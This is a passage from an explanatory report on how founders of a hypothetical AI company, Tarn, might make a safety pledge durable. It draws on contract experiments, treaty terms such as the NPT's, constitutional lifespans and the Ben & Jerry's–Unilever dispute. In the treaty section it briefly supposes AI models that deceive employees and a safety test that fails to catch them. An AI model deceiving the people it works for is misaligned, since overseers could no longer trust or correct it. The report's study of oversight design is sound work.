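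Dividing up the subjects makes responsibility easier to trace. The panel decides whether a test still measures the danger, so if that decision is wrong, the mistake is clearly the panel's. But the board can exploit the boundaries between subjects. It might call removing all limits on hacking a change of "method", which needs 60 days, when it is really a change of purpose, which needs a year and the charity's consent. Whoever classifies a proposal has much of the power over it, so the charter should give that job to someone other than the board, most obviously the panel. Dixon and Landau find that enforcement of constitutional tiers is often imperfect, and they look to public resistance as well as the courts.

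A reader can check the sceptic's charge at a particular company by asking who could force through each important change and who could stop it. If the board appoints the panel, sets its pay and controls what it sees, the answer is always the board, and the layers don't constrain it. In the version in the table, the board can't loosen the limit alone, the panel can't rewrite the policy alone, and the shareholders can't abolish the panel without the charity. This gives the charity a great deal of power, since it also chooses the panel and can block any change to the purpose, and the table doesn't show who chooses the charity's trustees.

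## Experiments and surveys on rigid and flexible contracts

The formal models discussed so far mostly assume that people care about what an agreement pays them, not how it is written. In laboratory experiments, many people also care about how much choice the agreement leaves the other side, and some will pay to punish a choice they think is unfair.

### When a low price feels like an insult

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that a contract gives both sides a reference point. Neither side feels entitled to anything the contract rules out, but each may hope for the best outcome it allows. If the contract leaves the price open, a seller who hoped for a high price may feel cheated by a low one and hold back effort, which Hart and Moore call shading.

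Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the idea in *Contracts as Reference Points* with 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, two buyers met two sellers, and a computer reshuffled the groups between rounds so nobody could build a reputation. A normal-quality product was worth 140 points to the buyer and a low-quality one 100. Normal quality cost the seller 20 points in the good state, which had an 80% chance, and 80 points in the bad state. Low quality always cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who wanted only money would never supply it. If they did not trade, the buyer and seller got 10 points each.

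The buyer chose a type of contract before anyone knew the state. Under a rigid contract, an auction among the sellers fixed the price, which never covered the seller's cost in the bad state. Under a flexible contract, the auction fixed only the minimum price. Once both sides had seen the cost, the buyer could choose any price from that minimum up to 140, but had to pay at least 95 in the bad state.

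Purely selfish players should always prefer the flexible contract, because it costs the buyer nothing in the good state and makes trade possible in the bad one. The results in the main version were different:

| | Rigid, good state | Rigid, bad state | Flexible, good state | Flexible, bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 40.7 | No trade | 51.1 | 98.4 |
| Low quality | 6% | No trade | 25% | 30% |
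| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 10 | 78.9 | 29.7 |
| Seller's average profit | 20.4 | 10 | 29.8 | 16.9 |

In the good state, sellers with flexible contracts were paid more but supplied low quality four times as often as sellers with rigid contracts. When a buyer with a flexible contract paid close to the minimum, fewer than 60% of sellers supplied normal quality, although nearly all accepted the same price under a rigid contract. To get work as good as under a rigid contract, a buyer with a flexible contract had to pay at least 75.

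The buyers chose their own contracts, so careless sellers might have ended up with the flexible ones. Fehr and colleagues could check this because every seller had traded under both types. Resentment of discretion was common but far from universal. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 24 supplied low quality only under flexible contracts, 27 never supplied low quality, and ten behaved in ways that clearly contradict the theory.

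Averaged over both states, buyers earned 77.9 points with rigid contracts and 68.9 with flexible ones, while sellers earned 18.1 and 27.2. Together they earned about 96 points under either contract. The rigid contract moved profit from sellers to buyers, and the better quality it produced only just made up for the lost trades.

Those totals depend on how often the bad state occurs, as Fehr and colleagues point out. If people behaved the same way at other odds, the profits in the table imply that buyers would prefer rigid contracts until the chance of the bad state reached about 48%. For the buyer and seller together, the flexible contract becomes better at about 24%. At a company like Tarn, the bad state is a future in which the pledge no longer fits the facts. Founders writing about technology that doesn't exist yet should probably expect that more than one time in four.

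### Narrower choices and inherited terms

Fehr and colleagues also ran two sessions in which a flexible contract allowed prices only up to 95. In the bad state, this left the buyer with a single possible price. Low quality fell from 30% to 5%, although sellers received slightly less than before. In the good state it fell from 25% to 19%, also at lower prices. Two sessions are not many, but the result suggests that an agreement can allow for different circumstances without causing much resentment if it leaves little choice within each one. A cap on a successor's discretion, like the one in the delegation example, might therefore also reduce resentment.

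In five other sessions, a random draw from the prices of earlier auctions set the terms instead of a new auction. The rate of low quality under rigid contracts rose from 6% to 16%, and rigid contracts were no longer significantly more profitable for buyers. Fehr and colleagues conclude that sellers accept a low fixed price because they see it as the outcome of fair competition.

This matters for founders because most successors inherit their terms. A researcher who compared several employers and chose Tarn for its pledge is like a seller who won the auction. A director who joins ten years later and finds an 80% voting rule in the charter is more like a seller whose terms were set at random, and may resent a rule the founders thought obviously fair.

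### Informal promises and later revision

In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder added two features of real contracts that the first experiment had left out. They combined new sessions with the old data from the main version, for a total of 692 people.

In one version, buyers offering a flexible contract could announce what they planned to pay in each state, without being bound by it. Low quality in the good state fell from 23% to 12%. It also fell in the bad state, from 23% to 16%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Buyers chose flexible contracts 70% of the time, up from 52%, yet these were still no more profitable for them than rigid ones. So an informal understanding of how buyers would use their discretion removed about half of the low quality in the good state, in a game with only two possible states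 and nothing hidden.

In the other version, the buyer could replace the contract after seeing the seller's cost, and the seller could not refuse. When buyers kept to a rigid contract's price in the good state, sellers supplied low quality no more often than before, even though the buyers could have changed the price. In the bad state, buyers raised the price in 80% of rigid contracts, which made trade possible. Rigid contracts now earned buyers 85.4 points on average, compared with 80.8 for flexible ones.

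Sellers' reactions depended on why the buyer had revised the contract. After a price increase that made trade possible, they supplied low quality in about 15% of cases, much as they did under flexible contracts. When a buyer used the power to pay less than the agreed price, shading (supplying low quality) was substantial. This roughly matches the distinction between learning and temptation, which the students could easily draw because they could all see the seller's cost.

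For founders, the result favours a definite commitment that can be revised over a clause that leaves the answer open from the start. Suppose Tarn's policy lets the board set the limit anywhere from 40 to 80 networks. Researchers who hoped for 40 will feel cheated if the board chooses 60, even if 60 is reasonable. If the policy instead says 50 and the board later proposes 60 because the test has changed, researchers can judge that reason. However, the experiment limited the harm a revision could do, since no buyer could push the price so low that a seller would have been better off not trading. Tarn's board could do far more damage with an unrestricted power to revise.

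### Rules that signal distrust

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) seems to point the other way, because restrictions in their experiment made people less cooperative. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each point given up. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free to choose any amount.

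| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when controlled | Average given when free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 18.7 |

Principals who set a low minimum lost more in goodwill than they gained in compulsory effort. Only the highest minimum produced a net gain. Most agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

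Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the original experiment's versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 students. They reported results that "largely conflict" with the original, mainly because the hidden costs they observed were small. In a 2012 version, they added a fourth repetition and concluded that hidden costs exist but are usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. These results give reason to expect some resentment of a new rule, but not to assume that it will outweigh what the rule achieves.

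The restrictions in the two sets of experiments also fall on different people. A buyer who chooses a rigid contract gives up the freedom to set a low price later, while Falk and Kosfeld's principal restricts someone else's freedom. Tarn's board is more like the buyer when it accepts a fixed limit that it can't loosen alone, so staff have little reason to take offence. A monthly quota of safety reports for every engineer would be closer to Falk and Kosfeld's minimum.

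Who imposes the restriction also matters. Falk and Kosfeld found that agents gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal did. Engineers may likewise resent a reporting duty less if the law imposes it on every AI company than if their own manager imposes it after an argument.

### Long relationships without enforcement

People in the contract experiments met a new partner every round. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, studied markets in which traders could stay together. When no third party enforced the contracts, traders formed lasting relationships without being told to. They mostly made private offers to particular partners, and if one side supplied poor work, the other ended the relationship. In the successful relationships, buyers paid generously and sellers worked hard from the start.

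When a third party did enforce the contracts, those relationships disappeared. Most trades were single transactions through public offers, and traders didn't care who their partner was. Brown and colleagues thus found that legal enforcement and loyalty were substitutes, at least where a contract could specify everything that mattered. A contract can rarely do that for a safety pledge, so enforcing the part a court can check doesn't necessarily make loyalty useless for the rest.

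A business customer of Tarn could punish a broken promise about reliability in the same way, by switching suppliers. But people who might be harmed by a Tarn model don't trade with Tarn, so they have no relationship to end. Close ties between Tarn and its biggest customers could make matters worse, if both sides profit from faster releases and avoid awkward questions about testing.

### What surveys of companies add

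Surveys cover relationships that last for years and involve much more money than those in experiments. Poppo and Zenger's finding that customised contracts and close working relationships tend to occur together relies on managers' own accounts. They measured performance by asking managers how satisfied they were with the cost, quality and responsiveness of a service. A manager who likes a supplier may answer all the questions generously, which would make the link between trust and performance look stronger than it is.

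In a 2015 meta-analysis, Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau pooled 149 studies covering about 33,000 relationships between organisations. Contracts, trust and shared norms together were associated with greater satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism. The strength of these links varied with the country's institutions, the kind and length of the relationship, and how researchers measured contracts. That range of settings makes it unlikely that detailed contracts usually destroy trust. But such analyses mainly pool correlations, which don't show what caused what.

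An invented example shows how misleading a correlation could be. Suppose 80 of 100 careful managers write detailed contracts, but only 20 of 100 careless ones do. Careful managers score 8 out of 10 for trust without a detailed contract and 7 with one, while careless managers score 4 and 3. A detailed contract therefore costs one point of trust in every case. The average scores are nevertheless

with a detailed contract: (80 × 7 + 20 × 3)/100 = 6.2

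without one: (20 × 8 + 80 × 4)/100 = 4.8

In a survey that didn't record how careful the managers were, detailed contracts would appear to raise trust by 1.4 points. Trust can also affect contracts. Poppo and Zenger suggest that partners who cooperate for a long time learn what to put in the next contract, and that the better contract then supports further cooperation.

The experiments and surveys agree more than their main results suggest. Brown and colleagues compared full enforcement with none, whereas most companies in the surveys have contracts that cover some duties and leave others to goodwill. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, principals couldn't explain why they imposed a minimum. Companies often negotiate contracts together and can explain the terms they want, which may make those terms less insulting.

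### From two traders to a mission

The experiments are a better guide to what people resent than to how much they will give up to retaliate. Students in the 2011 experiment earned only about $49 for two hours, and a seller who punished a buyer gave up roughly 28 cents. Tarn's engineers might have to risk shares worth millions to oppose the board, so fewer of them may retaliate. But some took the job because of the pledge and may care far more about a breach than a student cares about a low price.

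In the laboratory, low quality hurt only the buyer. But if an engineer at Tarn feels cheated by the board and checks the next test carelessly, much of the risk falls on the public, who had no part in the decision.

Likewise, a revision that both traders welcomed was good for everyone in the experiment, because it affected nobody else. But if Tarn's board and its investors agree to drop the pledge, both may gain at the expense of people outside the company.

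The students could also see immediately whether the seller's costs were high. Fehr and colleagues note that if the facts are even slightly unclear, each side may convince itself that the facts favour its own position. Tarn's board and its engineers could each read a disputed test this way. Giving an independent panel access to the test logs may prevent some resentment as well as some bad decisions, since engineers can more easily accept a looser limit if someone they trust has confirmed the reason for it.

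The experiments are least informative about the founders' own mistakes. The buyers and sellers knew that costs would be either 20 or 80 and knew the odds, which O'Keefe would call uncertainty rather than indeterminacy. A normal-quality product was still worth 140 points in the last round. No buyer discovered that they had been asking for the wrong product, as Tarn's engineers in effect did with the hacking test.

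## What treaties and constitutions show about built-in revision

The traders in the laboratory knew every cost that could arise. Governments that sign a treaty usually know much less about how it will affect them, so many limit how long it lasts.

### Signing for a limited term

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos models the choice between permanent and limited terms in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Two states expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains. If the terms were permanent, either state might refuse to sign for fear of a bad share. If the terms last only a few years, both can see how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. The more uncertain the states are about the division, the more likely they are to want a limited term. But a limited term is worth less to them if results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because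 they then learn little from experience.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two forces interact. Suppose a treaty gives one state an unfair advantage each year, whose size neither state knows. The variance s² measures how uncertain they are about it. The yearly results also contain random noise with variance n². After T years, the states can use the average result to correct the split, which on average removes this share of the squared error:

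s²/(s² + n²/T)

If s² and n² are both 4, five years of experience remove 83% of the error. If s² is still 4 but n² is 100, five years remove only 17%, and removing half takes 25 years. If n² is 4 but s² is only 0.25, five years remove 24% of an error that was already small, which may be too little to justify new talks.

Tarn's engineers could compare the hacking test's scores with real attacks and learn fairly quickly whether the test misses models that deceive employees. It would take them much longer to learn whether the pledge prevents a rare disaster. Five years without a disaster would be weak evidence either way, but a board that wanted to weaken the pledge could still cite them.

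One of Koremenos's examples of a series of limited terms is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, writes that Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A limited term made the quotas acceptable to both groups. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States, which bought coffee and normally opposed cartels, joined because it feared that its Latin American neighbours' economies would collapse. Koremenos thinks it probably would have refused a permanent agreement.

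Koremenos was replying to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had found that American treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote. He took this as a sign of deeper commitment. She objects that he ignored how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. Some permanent treaties last because they are too vague to require much, and she argues that the coffee agreements required bigger changes in behaviour than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. Founders can also mistake a mission clause's long life for commitment. "Tarn will benefit humanity" could survive for a century because it is too vague to constrain any board.

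### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main case study in Koremenos's 2001 article. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely. Italy and other states without nuclear weapons objected, partly because they didn't know whether inspections would put their civilian nuclear industries at a disadvantage, or whether the nuclear powers would keep their commitments. According to Koremenos's 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, the negotiators were still discussing the treaty's duration six years after the talks began. They settled on an initial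 term of 25 years from 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The United States campaigned to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book about that campaign, reports a real fear that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up mostly of developing countries, would prevent this. In May 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely without a vote. They also adopted a stronger review process, the goal of completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

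The case fits the model fairly well. After 25 years, governments knew that the inspections were tolerable and that most of their neighbours had stayed without nuclear weapons. But by making the treaty permanent in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the power to threaten a short extension if the nuclear powers did too little to disarm. They could still complain at the review conferences every five years, but the treaty would continue whatever those conferences decided. Governments did finish the text of a test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

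If Tarn's founders give the safety charity a vote every five years on renewing the pledge, the charity can use each vote to ask for better tests. The founders should therefore prevent any single vote from cancelling future ones, since a board under pressure would have a strong reason to offer the charity a generous package in exchange for a permanent settlement that suited the board.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed to be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period. Other governments disputed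 this. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Anyone who writes a delay into a charter should specify whether the delay starts over if the board withdraws its proposal and later revives it.

### How often treaties allow for change

One treaty can't show what governments usually do, so Koremenos collected a random sample of treaties. Koremenos (2009) describes the method in a working paper with the same title as the book. United Nations members must register their treaties, and the online collection held more than 50,000 at the time. She listed the agreements under subject headings covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, put them in random order, and checked each one against her rules for inclusion. For example, she left out agreements between one state and an international organisation, and agreements too vague to tell whether the parties kept them.

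At least two trained people independently answered more than 500 questions about each text, and they typically disagreed on about 4% of comparable answers. Other people judged which problem the states were trying to solve, such as uncertainty or a temptation to cheat. Because different people did the two tasks, someone who expected uncertainty to lead to limited terms was less likely to find that pattern by accident. The judgements about the problem are still the weaker half of the data, because negotiators often left no record of what worried them.

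Koremenos (2016) studies a sample of 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004. The first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the typical agreement has a limited term. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* finds that 70% let a state withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a state stop performing some duty in specified circumstances without leaving. Only 13 of the 234 have no limited term, withdrawal clause or escape clause. The chapters on monitoring and punishment show large differences between agreements on different subjects.

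| Provision | More common in | Less common in |
|---|---|---|
| Limited term | Economic agreements (over 80%) | Environmental and security agreements (about half) |
| Monitoring | Disarmament agreements (89%) | Monetary agreements (none) |
| Formal punishment | Economic and human rights agreements (almost half) | Security agreements (about one-sixth) |
| Reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty | Human rights agreements (32%) | Economic agreements (1%) |

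Many of the exits have conditions, such as giving notice, proving that circumstances are exceptional, or getting approval before using an escape clause. Koremenos argues that such conditions stop states from leaving whenever it suits them, much as the political penalty in Lohmann's model stops politicians from overriding the central banker over every disagreement.

The low figure for punishment in security agreements is surprising, since cheating on arms control can be very dangerous. Koremenos (2011) suggests that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose, to stay flexible or to accommodate very different members, and that everyone understands punishment could still follow. The NPT, for instance, doesn't list penalties. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because an agreement with no punishment clause can be counted as having an informal one. Koremenos tries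 to deal with this in her book by predicting which agreements will leave punishment informal.

### When the parties already know each other

Koremenos tested her theory on an earlier version of the sample in a 2005 article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, and found strong support for it. States used limited terms more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were burdensome.

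Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed those data to account for whether the states already had agreements with one another, which the original study had left out. States with such a history used limited terms more often, but less often included exit clauses or gave disputes to a third party. Past agreements also changed the relationship between uncertainty and the design of the agreement, so the same amount of uncertainty can lead to different provisions depending on the states' history with one another.

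One explanation is that partners with a good record expect the next negotiation to go well, so they worry less about letting an agreement expire and see less need for a judge or an emergency exit clause. An established relationship would then partly replace some legal terms and support others. But the correlation could also arise because friendly neighbours sign many treaties and argue less about each.

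This gives founders a reason to ask what relationship another organisation's terms depended on before copying them. A short renewable contract may work well between Tarn and a charity that has inspected its laboratories for ten years. If the charity is new and the board already resents it, the same contract gives the board an early chance to drop the charity.

The sample contains only agreements that came into force, a limit that reanalysis can't remove. Koremenos argues that under great uncertainty, states often won't sign without a limited term. The best evidence for this would be treaties that governments abandoned because they couldn't agree on a limited term, but the United Nations collection doesn't include those. She discusses this selection problem in an appendix to her book. The data also don't establish that the chosen terms produced good results. If governments usually choose limited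 terms when the future is unclear, that is some evidence that experienced negotiators find them useful, but the negotiators could all be making the same mistake.

A company's pledge also differs from a treaty in who negotiates its renewal. Each state has its own interests to defend when a treaty's term ends, but Tarn's board may have no other party to negotiate with when its pledge comes up for renewal.

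### Why constitutions last

A constitution is closer to a founding charter, because one generation writes it for successors who never agreed to it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tracked when national constitutions from 1789 onwards took effect and were replaced, and put their typical lifespan at about 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation would bind the next.

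Elkins and colleagues estimated how a constitution's features relate to its risk of ending in a given year. If that risk were always 3.6%, half of all constitutions would be gone after 19 years. If constitutions with a particular feature had a risk one quarter lower, half of them would be gone after about 25 years.

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend (up to a point), if more groups take part in making them and in the politics they establish, and if they are more detailed. The finding about detail contradicts the common advice to keep a constitution short and general, like the American one. They suggest that negotiators who work through the details discover their disagreements early, and that the effort gives them a stake in the constitution. Groups that took part also have more reason to defend the constitution later, and can more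 easily notice when a government breaks it.

Making a constitution easier to amend helps it last up to a point, after which it has the opposite effect. If people can't amend it when circumstances change, they may replace the whole document. But when amendment is too easy, every new majority may rewrite the constitution to suit itself, and nobody has much reason to defend the current version. The table illustrates both risks with invented numbers, assuming that a serious need for change arises in 10% of years and that half of the blocked changes lead to a new constitution.

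| Amendment procedure | Needed changes it blocks | Yearly risk from blocked changes | Yearly risk from passing majorities | Years until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 3% | 0.5% | 19 |
| Moderate | 30% | 1.5% | 1% | 27 |
| Easy | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 15 |

A company can also replace its founding document. If holders of 20% of Tarn's shares block every repair to the broken test, directors may try to move the staff and the models into a new company without the pledge. The founders would then lose the sound parts of the pledge along with the faulty one.

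### A long life is not the same as a good one

Researchers can easily measure how long a constitution lasts, but lifespan is a poor measure of success. By that measure, Chile's constitution looks more successful than South Africa's apartheid constitution, which ended in the 1990s, yet few people would call that ending a failure. Chile still uses its 1980 constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Later governments have amended it heavily, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

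In *A Long Constitution is a (Positively) Bad Constitution* (2016), George Tsebelis and Dominic Nardi found that among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, longer constitutions went with lower incomes and more corruption. Length isn't quite the same as detail, and corruption may lead people to write longer constitutions because they don't trust their politicians. Still, a feature that helps a constitution last may do little for the people who live under it.

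It's also hard to tell whether the amendment procedure causes a constitution to last longer. Elkins and colleagues adjust for political and economic conditions, but governments don't choose their procedures at random. A country whose parties trust one another may adopt a moderate procedure and also have few reasons to replace its constitution. Founders can learn from the data that very rigid and very loose procedures have both tended to go with shorter-lived constitutions, but they can't conclude that an 80% rule at Tarn would work better than a two-thirds rule.

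### Habits of amendment

Researchers also disagree about how to measure ease of amendment. They can score the formal hurdles, such as the size of the required majority, but then they miss how willing people are to use the procedure. If they count amendments instead, they mix up the difficulty of the procedure with the demand for change.

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal hurdles to amendment explained little about how often countries amend their constitutions. A better predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. They call the underlying attitude an amendment culture, a shared view of how acceptable it is to change the constitution, whatever the proposal.

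Germany and Japan both require two thirds of each house to approve a constitutional amendment, and Japan also requires a referendum. By 2020, Germany had amended its 1949 constitution more than 60 times, while Japan had never amended its 1947 constitution. The referendum requirement can't be the whole explanation, because no Japanese proposal had reached that stage, though some politicians may have held back because they expected to lose the vote. Many Japanese people also regard the constitution's renunciation of war as part of the country's identity, and allowing any change to the text might put that article at risk.

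Tsebelis answered Ginsburg and Melton in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), arguing that amendment rules do matter if researchers measure them properly. He counts whose agreement an amendment needs and considers how far apart those people's preferences can be. Demanding procedures make amendments rare, but easy ones only permit them, so countries with easy procedures can differ widely in how often they amend. On this view, a country's habits of amendment matter most where the procedure is easy, which makes the two positions less opposed than their titles suggest.

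A country's past amendment rate is also an imperfect measure of its culture. A country might amend each of its constitutions often because of long-running regional conflicts, even if its people dislike amending them.

If habit matters as much as Ginsburg and Melton think, Tarn's founders should start revising the test while little depends on the result. A company that has changed its test every year, with published reasons, can replace a bad one without a crisis. If a company has never changed its test, staff may treat the figure of 50 networks as sacred and resist even a stricter test. But outsiders who have seen ten harmless changes may not look closely at the eleventh.

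## Ben & Jerry's and companies owned by foundations

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and its owner, the consumer goods company Unilever, settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. A decision in 2021 then led to a dispute that is still in court. Few companies have let the guardians of their mission overrule an owner for so long, and legal scholars now use the case as a warning to AI companies.

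### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in the late 1970s and sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen to about half its peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company. The founders later said the law had forced the board to sell. Van den Hoek (2025) draws on earlier scholarship to reject this claim in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a note in a New York University law journal. Vermont law let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and the community, so the board could have refused. Its members either didn't know about this protection or chose not to use it.

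They instead negotiated an unusual agreement with Unilever. Fried and Reiter (2026) set out its terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever became the only shareholder, appointed the chief executive and took charge of finance and operations. An eleven-member board had primary responsibility for the social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. Unilever filled two seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed. The board could also block any use of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

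The agreement let the mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history. But van den Hoek points out that it included no procedure for changing the arrangement and no guidance on resolving conflicts between the two sides. For example, where to sell ice cream is an operational question that can also involve the social mission.

### Twenty quiet years

In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by the board's account Unilever dropped the plan. The company also released flavours supporting political causes and kept donating to charity. At times the independent directors considered suing Unilever, but they never did.

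Informal relations probably did much to keep Ben & Jerry's to its mission. Unilever had paid for a brand whose customers liked its politics, so silencing the board would have damaged what it had bought. Jostein Solheim, a former Unilever executive who ran Ben & Jerry's, called the social mission integral to how the company did business. In the reputation model's terms, neither side could gain enough from winning one dispute to justify losing the other's cooperation. The agreement itself did not have to settle a dispute that mattered more to Unilever than that cooperation.

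Van den Hoek calls the long peace "more a product of luck" than of good design, since nobody negotiating in 2000 could have foreseen the dispute of 2021. That is a little harsh, because Unilever gave way on keeping a factory open, which costs money. But twenty quiet years are weak evidence about rare, severe clashes. If the chance of one were 1% a year, a company would have an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one. At 5% a year, it would still have a 36% chance.

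Fried's test is stricter. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that a governance arrangement has to work for the long term, including under less congenial successors. That is the right test for founders choosing a structure, but it is too strict for judging whether the Ben & Jerry's arrangement did any good, because a factory that stayed open for years was a benefit even if the arrangement later collapsed. Nobody can say how much of the mission Unilever would have kept without the board.

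### From the Israel decision to the August 2026 ruling

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling in the settlements, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live.

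On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the occupied territories would end and that it wouldn't renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board publicly disowned that sentence the same day. Several American states then used laws against boycotts of Israel to order their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued.

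Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in July, and in August a judge refused to block the transfer, finding the alleged harm too speculative. When the board and Unilever settled that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. It later set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

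The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever refused to approve the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had picked, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found Unilever's first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and suppressing the board's statements about Gaza. The board later alleged that Unilever had also removed the chief executive for supporting the mission. Unilever denied the original claims and said the mission had moved towards one-sided and polarising topics.

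In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 only Magnum's two appointees were left on the board. Magnum planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose other directors.

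The former directors are challenging these changes. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funded, has won permission to join the lawsuit, as Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum replies that the new rules comply with the merger agreement.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed much of the case against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry’s tegen Unilever* reports that the judge dismissed seven of the ten claims outright and one in part. The two claims that survive whole concern unpaid money, one for Ben & Jerry's and one for the almond farmers. The case continues against Magnum. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy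 patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the dispute is about "the heart and soul" of the company. He wants to buy the company back, but Magnum has repeatedly refused to sell.

### Too little or too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. Nobody can write a bonus scheme that rewards benefiting society, so guardians have no financial reason to resist pressure for profit from investors, business partners and staff with shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that drift towards profit may be inevitable.

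Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals", because they choose one another and investors can't replace them. This freedom lets guardians resist investors, but it also lets them pursue a cause of their own or pursue the right cause badly. At worst, they harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter think this happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in November 2023. They favour a failsafe like Anthropic's, though they accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

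The evidence that the board harmed Unilever's investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value soon after the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month, as rising commodity prices squeezed its margins. Fried and Reiter mention the results but don't separate their effect from that of the announcement. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever's shares, less than a tenth of 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also failed to buy another company's consumer health business, and an activist investor had joined Unilever's board. The lawsuits and years of distraction are easier to attribute to the dispute.

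The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is stronger, because a licence that was about to expire became a permanent right. But if the board had said nothing, the chief executive would probably have renewed the licence and the sales would have continued. The directors lost the chance to end those sales later. They also won money for Palestinian farmers, which Fried and Reiter count as a cost to Unilever but the directors could reasonably count as a success.

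The two sides also disagree about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter say it concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the charter required it to be nonpartisan. But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also includes eliminating injustice in "international communities" and seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace. Wording that broad lets a self-selecting board commit the company to almost any cause. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

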